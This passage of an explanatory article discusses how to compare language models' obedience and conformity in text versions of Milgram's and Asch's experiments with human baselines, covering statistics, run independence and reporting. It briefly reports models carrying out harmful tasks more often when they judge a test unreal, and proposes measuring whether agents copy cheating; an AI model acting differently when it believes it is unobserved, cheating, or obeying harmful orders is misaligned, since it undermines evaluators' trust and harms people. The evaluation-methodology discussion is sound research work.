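However, the experiment shows the effect of telling a model which study it is in, not how often models recognize the study without being told. A model could recognize Asch's study from the lines and the unanimous group, and give the correct answer because it is familiar with the study. Models could therefore show zero conformity in the unnamed version whether they always recognized the study or never did.

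Earlier work that Bose cites is closer to the doubts of Milgram's participants. In it, models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognized a prompt as unreal. The direction is the same as in Milgram's questionnaires, where 52% of participants with some doubt went to the end, compared with 38% of those who fully believed. Unlike Milgram's doubters, who could have been wrong, a model that concludes a text version is unreal is right.

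Not telling models that an experiment is a simulation doesn't guarantee that they believe it is real, either. Ben-Zion's team didn't tell its models, but some of Milgram's participants guessed the truth without being told. Among the Milgram tests, the story about the sleepy driver comes closest to checking whether a model recognizes the experiment, and that test used a model from 2022.

### Comparing a model with itself

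A study can measure conformity without a human baseline by comparing a model's answers with and without the group. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did this with six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They wanted a task as natural for a language model as judging lines is for people, so they had the models fill a gap in a sentence, such as "the surgeon remained ______ throughout the long operation".

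Each model first filled the gap 100 times, which showed the words it normally used. It then answered multiple-choice questions 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the same word. The group always picked whichever word of a pair the model had chosen less often alone. If a model picked "composed" in 10% of trials alone and in 59% after the group picked it, its *conformity shift* was 49 percentage points.

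With ten other participants, the average shift was 49 points when the group picked another of the model's usual words. It was 30 points when the group picked a word that the model had never produced but that meant nearly the same as its favorite, 24 points for a word somewhat further away in meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

The 49 points are not comparable with Asch's 37%, because his students went along with a plainly wrong answer, while the models were mostly switching between two reasonable words. When both words are reasonable, it makes some sense to consider what others chose. The words with very different meanings are the closest equivalent of Asch's wrong lines, and the models almost never followed the group in choosing those.

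The shift also varied with group size. With one other participant, it was 22 points for the model's usual words, and it changed little between five participants and ten. Asch's results levelled off earlier, at about three opponents, and a single opponent had hardly any effect. The difference may reflect the task as much as the subjects, since one person's opinion is more useful for choosing words than for judging the length of a visible line.

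Rajasekaran and Vasileiou can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times because it starts each conversation afresh, whereas a person would remember the previous answer. Asch had to use different students for the test without a majority, so he could never compare one student's answers with and without it. Comparing a model with itself also removes most of the doubt about how hard the questions are, because its answers without the majority measure that directly.

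Researchers could use the same design to measure other kinds of influence, such as whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. They could give some agents a teammate that cheats and others one that doesn't, then compare how often the two groups cheat.

Someone running a network of agents could use this comparison to see how much cheating the agents pick up from each other. Asch's 37% would add nothing, because a wrong answer about a line isn't cheating and his students gained nothing by it. A human figure would be needed only to claim that AI agents copy cheating more readily than people do, and it would have to come from people who did the same tasks and saw the same teammates cheat.

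## Matching an AI test to a human baseline

So many human figures are available that a developer can nearly always find one that makes a model look good. The developer should therefore decide what the comparison is for before choosing the figure. It might be meant to show that the model behaves like people, that it is at least as trustworthy as people, or that it responds to the same pressures as people, and no single human rate can support all three claims.

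*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *human-level* AI, which does as well as people on a task, from *human-like* AI, which also makes similar errors and varies in its answers as people do. A claim that a model is human-like fails if the model obeys much less or much more often than people. If the claim is that the model is trustworthy, only obeying more often than people counts against it, and the developer also has to say which people set the standard. For a claim about which pressures affect the model, the evidence is how its obedience rate changes when the situation changes, and the overall rate hardly matters.

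### One result against three human figures

Suppose a model plays the teacher in a version of Milgram's experiment where a program sends it the experimenter's instructions and the learner's protests as text. The model goes to the last switch in 110 of 200 runs (55%). The developer could compare this with Condition 1 (26 of 40), because it is the best known, or with Condition 19 (15 of 40), because the experimenter had left and his instructions were recorded. The developer could also use the pooled figure (323 of 740), because it includes the most participants.

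A standard way to compare two rates is to divide the difference between them by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and people, and p is the rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For Condition 1, p is 136/240, or 0.567, so z is −0.10/0.086, or about −1.2.

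| Human figure | Human rate | Model minus people | 95% interval for the difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 65% | −10 points | −25 to +7 | −1.2 |
| Condition 19 | 37.5% | +17.5 points | +1 to +32 | 2.0 |
| 21 conditions pooled | 43.6% | +11.4 points | +4 to +19 | 2.9 |

The model is not clearly different from people when compared with Condition 1, but it is significantly more obedient when compared with the pooled rate. Both calculations are correct, so people who want to call the model safe and its critics can each choose the baseline that supports their view.

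Condition 2, where the learner protests in words and the experimenter replies, is probably the closest match to the test. In that condition, 25 of 40 people finished, which gives a z of −0.9. Condition 1, Condition 19 and the pooled rate are not good matches. The learner in Condition 1 never speaks. Condition 19 uses a recording, which can't answer a teacher who objects, whereas the program replies to each objection with a prod. The pooled rate mixes situations that have little in common with the test.

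Even so, the experimenter in Condition 2 was in the room, and Milgram's teachers obeyed less when the experimenter left. Condition 2's obedience rate of 62.5% may therefore be too high a baseline for a test in which the experimenter gives instructions only by text. Researchers could reasonably report Condition 2 as the main comparison and Condition 19 beside it, and acknowledge that the conclusion depends on how closely text instructions resemble instructions given in person.

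The developer should choose the human condition for comparison before running the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to state which results would have overturned their conclusion, and whether they recorded this in advance. For an obedience test, that record should name the chosen human condition.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The interval for the difference is compatible with a model anywhere from 25 points less obedient than the men in Condition 1 to 7 points more obedient, so the z of −1.2 doesn't show that the model behaves like them. Nor does it show that the model is at least as trustworthy as they were, because the model may be more obedient.

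To claim a match, the developer first has to set a margin, such as 10 percentage points. The usual test then requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the human and model rates to lie within that margin. A model can't pass with a human baseline of only 40 people. Even if it finished in exactly 65% of a million runs, the human rate would still be uncertain by about 12 points either way. If both true rates were 65%, a study would need about 390 people and 390 runs for an 80% chance of establishing a match within 10 points.

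### Why 200 runs are not 200 people

The calculations so far treat each run as if it were another person. This is fine if the question is only how often this model finishes when given this exact script, which 200 runs estimate well. But the runs all come from a single trained model and differ only because the model's word choice is partly random, whereas Milgram's 40 men had different upbringings, jobs and temperaments, and each took part once.

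That randomness may add very little variety. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and the model Llama 3.3 70B to rate, from 1 to 5, the ability of characters in sentences containing "even" or "only". They asked the model each question 20 times, at a *temperature* (the setting that controls randomness) that researchers often assume gives human-like variety. For sentences with "only", people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 2,400 replies. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, higher temperatures hardly changed the model's ratings.

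Brousse and Radpour conclude that repeated runs vary around one fixed judgment, while people differ because they interpret the sentence differently. They tested only one model on a single-step task. In a session with up to 30 decisions, random variation has many more chances to change the outcome, so the same model can finish in some runs and refuse in others. Their conclusion still applies to these longer sessions, because a model that finishes in 55% of runs isn't equivalent to a population in which 55% of people are obedient.

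Other researchers have found the same lack of variety. In a word-listing task in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), people came up with 476 different words, and even the most varied models produced fewer than half as many. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports that separate runs of GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers to questions about politics and morals. Some of those answers changed drastically when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so even ten thousand runs with one order would have given precise results that depended on that order.

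It would therefore be better to write ten versions of the obedience script, with different names and wording, and run each 20 times. Suppose the model still finishes in 55% of the 200 runs, but its true rate varies between versions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The standard error of the 55% is then

√(0.20²/10 + (0.55 × 0.45 − 0.20²)/200) = 0.071

or 7.1 points, twice the 3.5 points that the simple formula gives. The 200 runs carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. The z against the pooled human rate falls from 2.9 to about 1.5, and the z against Condition 19 from 2.0 to 1.7, so neither difference is significant any longer.

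Rajasekaran and Vasileiou handled this well in their conformity study. They had hundreds of answers to each question but calculated their intervals from the 60 combinations of six models and ten sentences. They also found large differences between models. With ten other participants, the average shift towards another of the model's usual words was 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A result from one model is therefore weak evidence about AI systems in general.

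Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimated how many people a model is worth when researchers use it in place of human participants. If 40% of people would say yes to a question and 60% of the model's replies are yes, a small sample of replies gives a wide interval that usually includes the 40%, but a large sample gives a narrow interval around the wrong answer. They looked for the largest number of replies that still gave reliable intervals on questions with known human answers, and used it to calculate how many people the model was worth. Among eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5 mini, the best was worth about 58 people on opinion questions. On school mathematics, each was worth about 20 people or fewer.

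The difference between runs and people also has practical consequences. Suppose a harmful order takes effect only if two people both carry it out, and each does so 65% of the time, independently of the other. The order then succeeds 42% of the time. If two copies of one model also obey 65% of the time each, but always make the same decision, the order succeeds 65% of the time.

### Comparing patterns across conditions

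A developer needs to test a model in at least two conditions to find out whether it responds to the same pressures as people. The table shows Milgram's results for Condition 2, where the learner was in another room, and Condition 4, where the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate. It also shows results for two invented models, both tested 200 times in each condition. The last column is the odds of continuing to the final shock in Condition 4 divided by the odds in Condition 2.

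| | Another room | Hand on the plate | Fall in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram's teachers | 62.5% | 30% | 32.5 | 0.26 |
| Model A | 55% | 50% | 5 | 0.82 |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 20 | 0.26 |

Model A's result in the first column is closer to the human one, but moving the learner closer hardly affects it. Model B is far more obedient than people, but moving the learner closer cuts its odds of finishing by the same proportion as theirs. Its drop in percentage points is smaller than theirs. A developer should report both the odds ratio and the change in percentage points, because a model that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. The human odds ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.65. This interval is narrow enough to distinguish the human teachers from Model A, but it would fit many models that resemble them only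 loosely.

Using more conditions makes the test harder to pass by luck. A model that responded at random would match the human order half the time with two conditions, but only one time in 24 with four. The human order is also partly uncertain, because the difference between 16 of 40 in Condition 3 and 12 of 40 in Condition 4 could easily be chance. Conditions with very different human results would be better, such as those in which fellow teachers refused (10%) and in which someone else pressed the switches (92.5%).

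A good test should also include changes that made little difference to people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, and they tended to exaggerate the size of effects. So a model's obedience may fall when the learner comes closer only because the model reacts to almost any change in the script.

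The learner's heart complaint would be a useful check, since 25 of 40 people gave the maximum shock without it and 26 of 40 with it. If mentioning it cut a model's rate from 60% to 10%, the model would be responding to something that hardly affected Milgram's participants. A fall of 10 or 15 points wouldn't show such a difference, because with 40 people in each group, Milgram could have missed an effect of that size.

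### A comparison with Asch's students

To measure conformity, the developer has to subtract the errors the model makes without a group. Suppose a model does Asch's 12 critical trials in 100 sessions alone and in 100 sessions after reading a majority's unanimous wrong answers. It gives 60 wrong answers out of 1,200 alone, spread over 30 sessions, and 480 out of 1,200 with the group, spread over 45 sessions.

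| | Alone | With the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' answers that were wrong | 0.7% | 36.7% | 36 points |
| Model's answers that were wrong | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| Students with at least one wrong answer | 5% | 76% | 71 points |
| Model's sessions with at least one wrong answer | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

Without the subtraction, the model appears slightly more conformist than the students, at 40% against 36.7%. With the subtraction, the group had about the same effect on both. The effects differ much more when measured per session. The group led most students to make at least one error, but it raised the share of the model's sessions with at least one error by only 15 points.

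Both comparisons are correct because the model's errors are more concentrated than the students'. In sessions where it followed the group at all, it gave nearly 11 wrong answers out of 12, while the students who gave in averaged just under six. One model produced all 100 sessions, so it would be wrong to describe them as 45 conformists and 55 independents. Perhaps the model's first answer in a session is partly chance, and it then stays consistent with what it has written. Asch similarly suggested that some students committed themselves early. The developer could check by replaying a session from just before the first critical trial to see whether the model makes the same choice again.

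Simple subtraction works less well on hard questions. If a model gets 30% of them wrong on its own and 55% wrong with the group, the difference is 25 points. But the group could mislead it only on the 70% it would have answered correctly, and 25 is about 36% of 70. The same calculation gives about 36% for Asch's students. A developer who uses hard questions should report both the difference and this share.

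### Whose behavior should set the standard

A claim that a model is trustworthy needs a human standard of acceptable behavior as well as a measured human result. Researchers usually use ordinary volunteers as the standard because they have data on them, but this sets a low bar. Milgram's result became famous because so many people did something that others found disturbing, with 65% continuing to the final shock. A model that does the same in 55% of runs has a lower rate, but this doesn't show that it is trustworthy if people find both rates alarming.

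The Milgram participants who refused to continue are a more attractive model, but because they are selected for refusing, their obedience rate is zero by definition and can't serve as a baseline. They most often stopped when the learner first asked to be let out. A developer could require an AI system to stop at the same point and count how many runs go further. If none of 200 runs does, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, though even that could mean many failures for a system with millions of users.

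AI systems could also be compared with what people expect of each other. Haslam and colleagues note that the 62.5% obedience rate in Condition 2 was 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted from reading the procedure, which puts their prediction at about one person in 800. By that standard, a model that finishes in 55% of runs does so about 440 times too often. The prediction was badly wrong, but read as a statement of what people think a decent person would do, it may be closer to what users expect from an AI system than the laboratory results are.

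People's predictions are also the right comparison for some tests. A researcher who describes the experiment to a model and asks what it would do is running a survey, so the model's answer should be compared with the answers of people who read a description. Almost any model would look admirable if its answer were compared with the 65% of Milgram's participants who obeyed to the end.

Professionals at work can be more obedient than volunteers, so they are not necessarily a stricter standard. In a 1966 study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor phoned nurses on duty with an improper order for medication. The label and the hospital's written rules gave the nurses grounds to refuse, but 21 of the 22 obeyed (Wilson interval 78% to 99%), according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. At a different hospital, 33 nurses and student nurses read about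 the situation and generally said they would not comply, so the gap between prediction and behavior appeared among professionals too.

The nurses' working conditions also mattered. In a 1977 study by Rank and Jacobson, nurses could consult others and complied less. An AI agent that handles hospital orders should therefore have the same chance to check a suspicious order in the test as in use. If it can ask a pharmacist, the 1966 nurses are a poor comparison.

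For a model that will do a professional's job, the profession's written rules are a better standard than how often its members broke them under pressure. The observed rate is still worth reporting, because employers can use it to judge whether replacing a person with the model would make things worse. But a developer shouldn't say a model meets "professional standards" just because it obeyed improper orders slightly less often than a group of nurses in which 21 of 22 obeyed.

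### Testing people on the same text

In all the comparisons with Milgram's conditions, the person was in a room, while the model reads text. The human group closest to the invented test is the text-only group in the virtual-reality study by Slater and colleagues. All 11 people in that group gave every shock, but their learner never protested. Only one of them said afterwards that they had wanted to stop, compared with 12 of the 23 people who saw and heard the learner object. The study therefore doesn't show what people do when they *read* a plea for release.

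A direct way to get a human baseline is to give a new group of people the same text, prods and scoring as the model. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) recommend matching the trials in this way and trying out the task on a small group first. They criticize comparisons that don't report how many people took part, and a claim of better-than-human image recognition that relied on one person. Ying and colleagues' results give a reason to test people rather than guess what they would do. They gave 117 people items from nine AI benchmarks, and the participants agreed with the supposedly correct answer only 69.7% of the time on average.

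Wei and colleagues published guidance on human baselines in 2025, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* relays several of its points. Researchers should calculate in advance how many participants they need, watch for bias in recruitment, and report the same statistics, with their uncertainty, for both people and models.

Extra runs of the invented model cost little, so the developer could do 2,000 of them. It would then need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 65%. Paying them for half an hour each at $15 an hour, the rate Ying and colleagues paid, would cost $1,500 before fees.

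Tests of obedience and conformity require one change to the guidance from Wei and colleagues, who recommend giving people strong incentives to do well when measuring what they can do. An obedience test has no good score to reward, and paying for correct answers reduced conformity in the Swiss repetition of Asch's experiment. A flat payment that people keep even if they stop early is closer to what Milgram offered.

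Inattention is a more serious problem, because someone who clicks "continue" 30 times without reading would count as fully obedient. Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks for online participants, and the researchers should decide in advance whom to exclude. The researchers also need to tell people and the model the same thing about whether the learner is real, and ask both afterwards what they believed.

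A text version would probably be easier on participants than Milgram's laboratory. In Slater's study, the average heart rate rose from about 78 beats a minute at rest to 79 near the end in the text group, and from 70 to 78 in the group that saw and heard the learner. But a milder task may measure something else. Suppose 170 of 200 people (85%) finish the text version. The model's 55% would be far below the human rate, which would be a fair result for that task. But the gap might only mean that few people feel much conflict over a typed scream, in which case the developer would have learned little about how people or the model treat a person in pain.

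Even so, a new group of people taking the same test is the best baseline for a claim that the model behaves like people *on this test*. Using one removes the differences in script, period and scoring that affect every comparison with results from the 1960s. Researchers can report Milgram's figures alongside the new results as evidence of what people did when the situation seemed real.

### Doing without a human baseline

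For some purposes, the developer doesn't need a human figure. If the aim is a model that never carries out an order to torture someone, the developer needs to measure how often the model does so. A rate of 20% would be unacceptable even though 65% of people went to 450 volts. Ying and colleagues limit their recommendations to tests that aim at human-like behavior, and point out that copying human errors can be counterproductive when a task has a right answer. The developer also doesn't need human participants to compare a model's behavior with and without a group or an order.

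*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts a missing human baseline if the developer explains why one would be impractical or uninformative and offers another point of reference, such as a limit set by an expert panel or another model's result. It warns that comparisons with other models can hide a gradual rise in absolute risk. If each new model completes the procedure in two more runs per 100 than the last, developers can describe every change as small while the rate rises from 2% to 20% in nine releases. A fixed limit avoids this problem. A developer who allows at most 1% could require 300 runs with no completions, which would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, at least for the scripts in the test.

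The main argument for keeping a human figure is that readers will otherwise guess one, and the psychiatrists' prediction suggests their guess will be far too low. Someone who assumes that nearly everyone refuses will misjudge what would change if a model replaced human staff. For a safety test, the developer can report Milgram's rate as context and still use the fixed limit to decide whether the model passes.

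### What a report should state

- The claim the comparison is meant to support, and whether the developer chose the human figure before seeing the results.
- The human condition in words, with its date and its counts, such as "26 of 40, New Haven, 1961".
- What counts as obeying or conforming, whether the rate is per answer or per participant, and how often the model and people err with no group present.
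- The differences between the two procedures, including what each side knew about the learner and how it could refuse.
- The number of models, script versions and runs of each version, with an interval that allows for differences between versions.
- The result against the next most plausible human figure, particularly if it changes the verdict.
- If there is no human baseline, the reason for leaving it out and the limit or comparison that replaces it.
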